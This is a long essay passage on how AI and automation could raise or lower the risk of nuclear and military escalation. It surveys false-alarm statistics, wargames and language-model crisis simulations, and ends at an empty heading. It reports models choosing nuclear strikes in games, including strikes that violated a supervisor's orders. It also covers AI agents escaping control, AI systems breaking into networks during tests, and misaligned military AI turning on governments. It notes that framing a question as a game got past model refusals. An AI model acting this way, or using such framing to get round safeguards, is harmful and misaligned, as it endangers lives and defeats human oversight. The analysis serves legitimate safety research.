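The standard remedy is a second sensor that works differently, such as a radar to check a satellite. If both have the error rates above and fail independently, the probability that both give a false alarm on the same day is 1 in 10 billion, and an alarm from both is almost certainly real. Requiring both alarms lowers the chance of detecting an attack only from 99% to 98%. But most of the benefit disappears if some faults affect both sensors.

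| What sets off the alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 9% |
| Two sensors that fail independently | 99.99% |
| Two sensors, where 1 in 100 false alarms on one also triggers the other | 91% |
| Two sensors, where 1 in 10 does | 49% |
| Two sensors that always fail together | 9% |

Real systems have had such faults. In November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed the same false Soviet attack, a massive one, because a training scenario had got into the computer that supplied them all. Officers found the error by checking directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

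Modern warning networks have more places where a shared fault can occur. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, describes how the warning of a missile launch over the Korean peninsula would probably pass through automated processing, software that merges data from several sensors, and networked command systems before any person saw it. Each layer saves time but gives an attacker another way in. An error in the program that merges satellite and radar data can corrupt the data from both, even though the two sensors may share no parts.

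Using the same AI model in many places has a similar effect on judgement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the variety of thinking that lets people notice what a shared model misses. If two intelligence agencies put the same question to the same model, their two reports amount to one opinion.

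### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the country's new Oko early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Scharre's book *Army of None* explains that relations were already dangerously bad because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks before. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he had no power to launch anything himself. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) argues that a confirmed warning would have given the Soviet leadership reason to fire.

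Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new and might be faulty, and ground radars had detected nothing. The cause of the alert turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

The first of these reasons can be added to the calculation above. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would look that small. The chance that the alarm is real then drops from 9% to about 0.2%. A programmer could have written that rule into the software, and it would have given the right answer that night. But an enemy could use such a rule to work out how many missiles it could fire before the alarm was taken seriously. Petrov didn't need a rule, and he could have weighed a reason that no designer had thought of.

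The Petrov case supports putting a person between the sensor and the leader, and giving that person the freedom and enough time to doubt the sensor. It does not show that people reliably catch false alarms. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at about even, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

### Machines that react to each other

Two systems can each behave sensibly and still produce a disaster together. For example, two navies might use software designed to answer any hostile act in exact proportion. Neither side wants a bigger fight, but each system overestimates the other's last action by 10%, so every reply is 10% stronger than the one before. After 25 replies, the exchange is almost 11 times as intense as when it started. Both governments have more than three weeks to notice and stop it if each reply takes a day, but only about four minutes if each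 takes ten seconds. Testing either system alone would probably reveal only a small error in its estimates.

Financial markets have had an accident of this kind. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value rises and falls with the whole market. The two US regulators that investigated found that the program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

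High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts at first, then began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This raised trading volume, and the original program was set to sell faster as volume rose. Other firms' programs detected something abnormal and stopped buying. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, with more than half of that fall occurring within about five minutes. Shares in some large companies sold for a cent.

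An automatic rule at the futures exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the strangest trades.

The comparison with war holds in several ways. The trading firms kept their programs secret from one another, as armies do, so nobody could test in advance how the programs would interact. Each program followed instructions that had made sense on earlier days. Armies are arguably in a worse position, because the trading programs had interacted every day for years, while rival weapons may first interact in a crisis.

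Weapons that use AI are also likely to perform worse in conditions their developers didn't train or test them for. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a system patrolling a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back or recommends doing so. If the other side has a similar system, the exchange could continue before either government learned about the first shot.

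War is less prone to such a crash in some respects. Ships and troops take hours or days to move, missiles take time to fly, and launchers run out of ammunition. An algorithm can reverse a trading position thousands of times a day, but it can't redirect an armoured division that often. The analogy therefore fits cyber operations and swarms of small drones best, and large ground wars worst.

War also has no equivalent of the exchange that ended the 2010 crash, which had authority over all the traders and could stop them at the same instant. No such authority exists over two states, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outruns human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". It warns that leaders could then struggle to end a war as well as to keep it small. To stop the proportional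 navies, for example, both systems would have to pause at about the same time, and whichever side paused first would be hit next.

### The fear of being struck first

Machines can also make it more tempting for people to start a war deliberately, even though both sides would prefer peace. Suppose a state would lose *F* in a war that it started and a larger amount, *W*, in a war that its rival started, because the rival's opening attack would destroy part of its forces. If the chance that the rival is about to attack is *p*, and waiting otherwise means peace, then waiting costs *p* × *W* on average. Attacking costs *F* for certain. Attacking first looks better when

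*p* > *F* / *W*.

With *F* at 80 and *W* at 100, the state would have to be more than 80% sure that an attack was coming. If fast autonomous weapons let whoever moves first destroy most of the other side's forces, so that *F* falls to 40, the threshold falls to 40%. The rival can do the same sum, which makes it more likely to attack and so raises *p*. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it can grow without any new hostile intention on either side.

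Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, applies this reasoning to the United States and Russia in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A state facing weapons that decide at machine speed would fear a sudden and possibly decisive attack, and might strike first while it still could. Once fighting had begun, fear of a quick defeat might push it towards using nuclear weapons.

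In Laird's example, Russia invades the Baltic states in about 2030. As part of a campaign to drive the invaders out, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same radars and command networks, so Moscow might conclude that NATO was preparing to destroy those forces, and use them while it still could. This would be inadvertent escalation even if people made every important decision.

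Restraint can be hard for a machine to recognise. A government may reduce its attacks to signal that it is ready to talk. Laird argues that an autonomous weapon instructed to exploit every opening might treat the lull as a chance to advance. Designers could instruct it to respect pauses, but an enemy may also pause to reload.

Better intelligence can also create pressure to strike first, even without autonomous weapons. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND worried about AI that could combine large amounts of sensor data and public information. A country that believed a rival could find its hidden missiles this way might take drastic steps to protect them. That belief would matter in a crisis even if the rival's software didn't work.

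### RAND's wargame

The best-known exercise on these dangers is a wargame that RAND published in 2020 as part of *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the set-up in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in a future Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all four countries had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could lead to escalation at the same speed.

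In the game, the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The fighting grew until people died, although the designers had wondered beforehand whether robots might just destroy each other without anyone caring. Wong says the first deaths made it a different game.

Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, which resembles the automated nuclear threats described earlier on a smaller scale. But a state most wants to look determined just when it most needs people to be able to step in. The report concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones and that machines will probably be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

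This evidence is suggestive but thin. RAND called the report exploratory, confined it to conventional conflict and recommended more games with other scenarios. The machines were imaginary, so their behaviour came from the people who designed and ran the game. The game is therefore better evidence about how people react to fast machines than about what such machines would do. Laird's commentary doesn't add independent support, because Laird co-wrote the report.

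Wargames in general have similar weaknesses. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point to small numbers of runs, uncontrolled variables and a bias towards action. Players who have given up a day for a wargame may not want to spend it waiting. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the broader criticism that researchers have rarely tested the claim that AI makes crises less stable. The game is a reason to take machine-speed escalation seriously as a possibility, but it can't be used to estimate how often such escalation would happen. Since 2020, researchers have also had language models make the decisions in simulated crises, which at least gives them real machine decisions to study.

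### War provoked by a third party

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened, and many considered the idea far-fetched. Johnson argues that AI and cyber tools now make it more plausible, because even a third party without nuclear weapons could set off a war by making two nuclear-armed states believe the worst of each other.

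A fake news story came close to this pattern in 2016. A website reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

In one of Johnson's fictional scenarios, a group attacks the computer networks of two rival states and makes each attack appear to come from the other state. One state, convinced that a larger attack is coming, strikes first. In another, someone floods social media and open mapping sites with false satellite images of a state's mobile nuclear launchers leaving their bases. The state's rival can't confirm or disprove the images, its generals press for a response, and it attacks. In the last, hackers hired by a third state leak a fake video into one state's intelligence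 system, where AI software collects and analyses it. The video shows a rival state's commanders planning a surprise attack.

Each scenario combines dangers from the earlier mechanisms. The forged evidence acts as a false alarm designed to look real. If it reaches several agencies, their reports will seem to confirm each other. Fear of being struck first then discourages leaders from waiting for a proper investigation. The 2010 crash offers a small parallel. A trader working from a house in London later pleaded guilty to placing and cancelling large orders to mislead other traders' programs, though how much this contributed to the crash is disputed.

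A government that blames the wrong party for an attack could make a serious mistake in its response. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants had to advise the US president during a global cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped control. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the agents themselves. A government may have to choose a response before its investigators are sure who is responsible.

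Johnson's scenarios are weakest at the last step, which requires a government to attack a nuclear-armed rival on unconfirmed evidence, knowing that retaliation could destroy it. Johnson acknowledges other endings, in which software exposes the forgery or the accused state gives private assurances. The 2016 case supports the possibility of such endings, since an official denial was enough. A limited clash is much easier to provoke. Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in 2026 because of a false report produced with a language model, although nobody had set out to deceive them.

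When Johnson wrote, interfering with nuclear warning systems was probably beyond most non-state groups, but it has since become easier. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI systems had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during routine tests. Military warning networks are better protected than those of ordinary companies, but a provocateur could choose easier targets, such as the news and commercial satellite images that intelligence agencies also use.

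### When nobody is left to refuse

A soldier who receives a terrible order can ask whether it is genuine, carry it out slowly or refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, members of an elite security unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

An army turns a broad order, such as taking an island, into thousands of narrower ones as the order passes down the ranks. It needs obedience to act as a unit, but it also gives each person a little room for judgement, up to refusing a plainly unlawful order, so a corrupted commander doesn't automatically corrupt everyone below. Torges argues that automation could remove this protection.

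The process Torges describes starts at the bottom of the chain of command. The US Air Force is developing drones that accompany a crewed fighter, so that one pilot directs several aircraft that would otherwise each have a pilot. A lead drone could then take an order such as "suppress the air defenses in that sector" and divide the work among a swarm. Software might replace the next level of command, and the one above that. In the extreme case, one person at the top directs an entirely automated force that carries out every order without question.

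Replacing officers with obedient machines can quickly weaken the protection against unlawful orders. If an order has to pass through ten officers and each has a 20% chance of stopping it, the chance that it gets through is roughly 11% (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). If machines replace eight of the officers, the chance rises to 64%. Real officers influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but there would still be fewer chances to stop the order.

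Whoever holds the few remaining points of control then controls the force. Torges identifies three dangers. A foreign enemy could hack these points, the people still in charge could use them to stage a coup, or the machines could make catastrophic mistakes or turn against the government because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their makers didn't intend. These dangers begin long before an army is fully automated, because they depend on how few points control a decisive share of its strength.

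Some governments may see an advantage in having fewer people in the chain of command. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson suggests that an authoritarian state that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a small circle of trusted officials is involved in using them. This would protect the ruler from disloyal officers, but it would also leave almost nobody able to stop a reckless ruler.

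Torges's conclusion depends on the machines obeying orders. Language models already refuse some requests, and a military system could in principle refuse unlawful orders more consistently than frightened soldiers. Many soldiers have carried out atrocities when told to. But a thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same choice, so together they are closer to a single check than to a thousand independent ones. Whoever controls the software may also be able to remove its ability to refuse. Torges proposes safeguards borrowed from nuclear command, including checks on top leaders, who have little reason to want them.

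Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts scenarios in which AI systems use military force to overthrow governments, and thinks seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people suggest. This is a fair challenge to the idea of a takeover by misaligned AI, but it applies less to a coup by officials who already hold command. Steckler also accepts that poorly controlled military AI poses large and immediate threats short of a takeover.

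### How AI could make war less likely

AI could also weaken some of the mechanisms above. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several uses in early warning. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. Equipment faults have caused several nuclear false alarms, so AI might also help by recognising unusual readings that come from a failing sensor.

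In the invented example, reducing false alarms tenfold would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 9% to about 50%, and a hundredfold reduction would raise it to 91%. Leaders would also face far fewer alarms that required a decision. Software that recognised sunlight on clouds might have prevented the false alarm that Petrov faced.

This benefit can disappear if people trust the system too much. The danger from false alarms depends on how often they happen and how likely leaders are to act on one. If false alarms become ten times rarer, but the chance that leaders act on one rises from 1% to 20% because the system is so rarely wrong, the overall danger doubles. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson cites psychological research suggesting that automation bias grows as a machine becomes more reliable. Training could include convincing false alarms so that operators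 keep the habit of checking.

AI can also give leaders more time. If analysts need eight minutes to compare satellite, radar and intelligence reports and software can do it in two, a president facing a 30-minute missile flight gains six minutes to call advisers or contact the other side. A state might lose those minutes by planning to respond sooner. Using AI to speed up an attack gives the rival less time to decide. The argument that AI is stabilising is therefore strongest for software that checks warnings and helps leaders communicate, and much weaker for faster weapons.

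Agahi also argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch, but that deciding whether the launch is a threat requires political and military context the system may lack. Some of that context, such as notices of planned missile tests, can go into the software, but a rival's intentions are harder to supply. Human judgement has failings too, and Johnson accepts that AI might help correct some of them, including groupthink and the reluctance to abandon a failing plan because people have already committed so much to it.

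The use of AI in nuclear operations, the most direct way a machine could cause a nuclear war, has become a little less worrying. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp judged that it was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued on uses such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. They also saw modest progress towards international agreement on human control, including a public statement by China and the United States in November 2024 that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and operations, and had used it in the war with Iran. Even if people keep control of nuclear launches, a mistaken intelligence report or a fast conventional clash could still put them in a crisis.

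## How do language models behave when they command a simulated crisis?

Since 2024, researchers have run wargames in which language models command states. A model can play many crises in the time a group of officials needs for one, and it gives a written reason for every move. Researchers can also rerun a crisis with one detail changed, which is very hard to do with people. In most of these experiments the models escalated, but how far depended heavily on the model, the rules of the game and the wording of the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers).

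### Early experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight states in a fictional world. Over 14 simulated days, each state chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a language model simulated the results. Some runs began peacefully and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often suddenly and in no clear pattern. They tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

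GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive of the five models, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the simulation's design. It was the only one whose developer had not trained it on people's ratings of its answers, a step companies use to make models more helpful and less harmful.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a game with no nuclear options, set in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed.

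Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies, which date from 2023 or earlier, but at least one later generation has behaved similarly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. Better reasoning didn't remove the problem, and the test included simulated nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

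### Payne's nuclear tournament

In the best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One fictional state had more and better nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

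In every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced a move (its signal) and separately chose its actual move (its action), so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options: eight concessions up to complete surrender, a return to the starting positions, 11 kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, and ten nuclear steps. The nuclear steps ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities.

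Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear step, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a step one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
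| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Action matched signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The percentages in the top three rows are out of 14 for each model, because Payne counted both sides of a model's game against itself. The tactical threshold is the rung for a limited nuclear strike on a military target. Payne's count for this threshold also includes every higher rung, two of which are threats against cities, and moves that an accident raised to a higher rung. The count therefore somewhat overstates how often the models deliberately used nuclear weapons.

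The 95% figure widely quoted in news reports has caused some confusion. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses it for games with nuclear threats. Payne's paper gives 95% both for games where the two sides threatened each other and for games where at least one side crossed the tactical threshold.

Neither figure means that a model chose a nuclear strike 95% of the time. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post criticising the study, points out that even the most aggressive model was at or above the tactical threshold in at most 11% of its actions. The two kinds of figure are compatible because a game has many turns. If a player has an 11% chance of crossing the threshold in each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of crossing it at least once in a 16-turn game is

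1 − (1 − 0.11)^16 ≈ 85%.

The rate per game matters more for safety, because even one nuclear strike would be catastrophic. But that rate depends on how long the game lasts, so it doesn't measure how likely a model is to recommend a strike when asked once.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action in the tournament was a return to starting positions, which the models picked 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Nuclear threats did little to make opponents back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated in the next turn only about a quarter of the time.

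The models differed in how closely their actions matched their signals. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, but in the middle of the escalation ladder it went further than its signal 70% of the time. Gemini was unpredictable throughout, and in its written reasoning it described its reputation for unpredictability as useful. GPT-5.2 mostly announced restraint and then showed it, at least in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely push it.

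### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn maximum, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won by the deadline, the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its median peak escalation rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to a level between a threat against cities and a final warning.

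A player who is behind can hold back and hope to recover later, but not on the last turn. In a simulated contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and noted that it had no later turn in which to recover. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but did not rule it out. That would be a serious problem for safety testing, because a model could look restrained in every test without a deadline.

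However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. In one game, the players were told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that all options must be considered because defeat would destroy the country's political system. The mineral contest is the best evidence that deadlines matter by themselves, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games there even though the scenario text didn't mention them.

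Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from the accident rule. In one game it chose a final warning, the rung just below all-out war, and an accident raised that choice by one rung. In the other it chose several tactical strikes, and an accident raised that choice by three. The 14% in the table would be zero if it counted only GPT-5.2's deliberate choices. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent enemy strike.

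The forum post's broader complaint is that accidents under the rule could only make an action more aggressive. They happened 46 times in 21 games and affected what the opponent saw, so an accident could provoke a real escalation in the next turn.

Still, the accidents show a danger in GPT-5.2's approach. A player that makes five nuclear-level moves, each with a 10% chance of an accident, has a 41% chance of at least one accident. A "controlled" strike three rungs below all-out war is safe only if no accident happens, and real nuclear forces have accidents too.

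### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring system favoured aggression. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated more, in proportion to the gap. If the two sides chose escalation levels *a* and *b*, the first side's gain was roughly

*k* × (*a* − *b*),

where *k* is a constant. Whatever the opponent did, a higher *a* gained more territory. Escalation did cost both sides some of their forces, but nothing in the conditions for victory counted dead civilians. A threat against cities also had its full effect on territory only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to cross the tactical threshold. The models saw descriptions of the options without the numbers, but they could see from earlier turns which moves had gained ground.

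Under these rules, a concession lost territory and gained nothing unless the opponent chose to make one in return. This makes the absence of concessions less surprising, although a side about to lose anyway would have risked little by trying one. Payne's tournament is good evidence of how far these models will go when a game rewards winning, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if they had to weigh a disputed province against millions of lives.

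A smaller experiment by League and Dawson supports this reading. AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

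League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the models' disposition, cause the escalation. They contrast this with a view they attribute to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, that models escalate because their training text contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson say they ran each version too few times to tell which explanation is right. Their players could write their own moves, while Payne's had to pick from a list.

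Objectives can't fully explain this behavior, because models behave very differently in the same game. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on the final move of a contest with a state that had no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, and the enemy couldn't retaliate. In the most informative version, the advised state was going to win even without launching. Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch in 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of runs, Gemini Pro 3.1 in 53%, and GPT-5.2 in all of them.

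GPT-5.2 seems pacifist in Payne's games without deadlines and extremely aggressive in Touchent's. This may be because, under Touchent's prompt, the leadership expected to win, the move was the last and there was no risk of retaliation. A model's behavior evidently depends on both its disposition and the rules of the game, so a single experiment can't show how it will behave under other rules.

Touchent was mainly interested in how the prompt's language affected the models' decisions. When the same prompt was in Japanese instead of English, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40% to zero and Gemini Pro's from 53% to 13%. Sonnet's Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and human lives, which the prompt did not mention. The models that launched almost every time in English did so in Japanese too.

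Touchent presented the task as an academic game partly because several models, Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Results from games may therefore overstate what a model would do if an official asked it directly. The results also show that someone could get an answer by calling the question a game.

### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

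Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios on nuclear policy, half of them about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They changed the country and added sentences to turn these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, along with several from Chinese companies.

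In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a state to do one of five things: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up between 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE and 23% for Zhipu's GLM, and almost all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended using them.

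These figures are far below Payne's, and the number of turns explains only part of the gap. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, still much less than the 64% to 86% that Payne found. The benchmark also had no opponent, no score and no winner, which probably explains much of the rest.

The models were often inconsistent. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Even a fairly steady model could score this low, since one that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row on only about 44% of prompts. But on 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might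 produce very different advice. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution, because Gemini was both the most consistent model and the one that most often recommended nuclear use.

How often the models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on the country they were advising, even though the rest of the scenario was identical. The average was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and many answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The difference may even be useful to an analyst trying to predict North Korea's behaviour. It is more worrying in a system that advises a government, because the advice would depend partly on that country's reputation.

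Adding pressure through wording had less effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers by at most about eight percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. Payne's deadlines had a much bigger effect, perhaps because they changed what a player stood to lose as well as how the situation was described.

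A list of five options leaves out much of what a government can do in a crisis, such as sending a private message or asking for more intelligence. To see how much this mattered, the researchers added a "None of the above" option to a sample of prompts. The models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, and when they did, they usually proposed a mixture of the listed options or added conditions. Across all the topics, only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed had a nuclear element. The fixed list therefore distorts the results somewhat, but it doesn't seem to have often led models to give nuclear answers they would otherwise have avoided.

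How readily a model escalates is also a poor guide to its other advice. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against treating the results as a ranking of models' fitness for nuclear decision support.

### Can a better prompt make a model cautious?

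Elbaum and Panter argue that alarm over escalation is premature because simple changes can make models escalate less. Using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, they repeated the peaceful-start version of the 2024 game by Rivera and colleagues. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack. They changed either the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and ran each version ten times.

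| Change | Mean escalation score |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 |
| Instruction to think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |

The most effective change was an instruction to the model to write down private thoughts about how to de-escalate before it acted. This added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 and cut the mean score by 57%. Nuclear attacks disappeared, although there had been only about six across the ten original runs. Elbaum and Panter argue that the same methods should work at least as well on better models, because a small model with little safety training was a hard test.

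The effect of temperature probably depends on the model. A language model picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability. Temperature *T* raises the ratio between two words' probabilities to the power 1/*T*. A word that is four times as likely as another at temperature 1 is therefore 16 times as likely at 0.5, and at 0.01 the model almost always picks it over the other. Lowering the temperature thus makes a model do what it usually does more consistently. This removes rare attacks from a model that is usually restrained, as Mistral-7B seems to have been. It would probably make Claude Sonnet launch even more often in the version of Touchent's game where neither side was ahead, since Sonnet already launched in 93% of those runs.

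The de-escalation prompt is more promising, but Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the states achieved their goals. A state that abandoned an ally at the first threat would have scored very well. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four to other models that had learned to exploit its restraint. That game rewarded aggression, but real rivals can also exploit predictable restraint. A useful prompt would have to reduce needless escalation without making the state easy to bully, and nobody has yet shown that a prompt can do this for any of these models.

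Instructions can also make a model more likely to launch. In the version of Touchent's game where a launch was unnecessary, telling Claude Sonnet to reason only in English, the language it was presumably using already, raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. Telling it to reason in Japanese, with the same English prompt, brought the rate down to 37%. If a harmless-looking sentence can more than double the launch rate, a cautious prompt is a fragile safeguard, particularly when users can add their own text. Cautious prompts are easy to add and worth using, but a system with any real authority would also need guardrails that don't depend on wording.

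### Comparisons with people

Most of these studies don't show whether the models are more aggressive than people, because nobody gave people the same task. Payne compares the models with history, in which no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but the tournament had no human players. The benchmark has no human answers either. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which reports on eight models bargaining over Greenland, lists the lack of a human comparison among its limitations and proposes having students or experts play the game.

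*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1, with groups of MBA students in four simulations, three of international crises and one of a wildfire in the United States. The models and students received the same briefings and options. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so the second-round agreement is about what random guessing would produce.

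Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, and some models increased the severity more sharply than the students did. Even so, the models did not push for war, and they mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation. Agreement between the models and the students fell, which Solopova and colleagues take as a sign that models and people adapt differently as a crisis develops.

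A simpler explanation is possible. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, but under the published prompt, a model decides both rounds for every country in one reply. If the researchers used the prompt as published, the models had to plan their second move without knowing the results of the first.

MBA students are also poor substitutes for cabinet members. More seriously, no simulation can reproduce the fear of a real nuclear war, for officials or for students. Human players know that nobody will die, and they may take risks that they would refuse in office. A fair comparison with people would show whether a model is unusually aggressive for a player in a game, but not how the model or the people would behave in a real crisis. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) doesn't claim that a model's behaviour mirrors that of leaders or states.

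### Newer models

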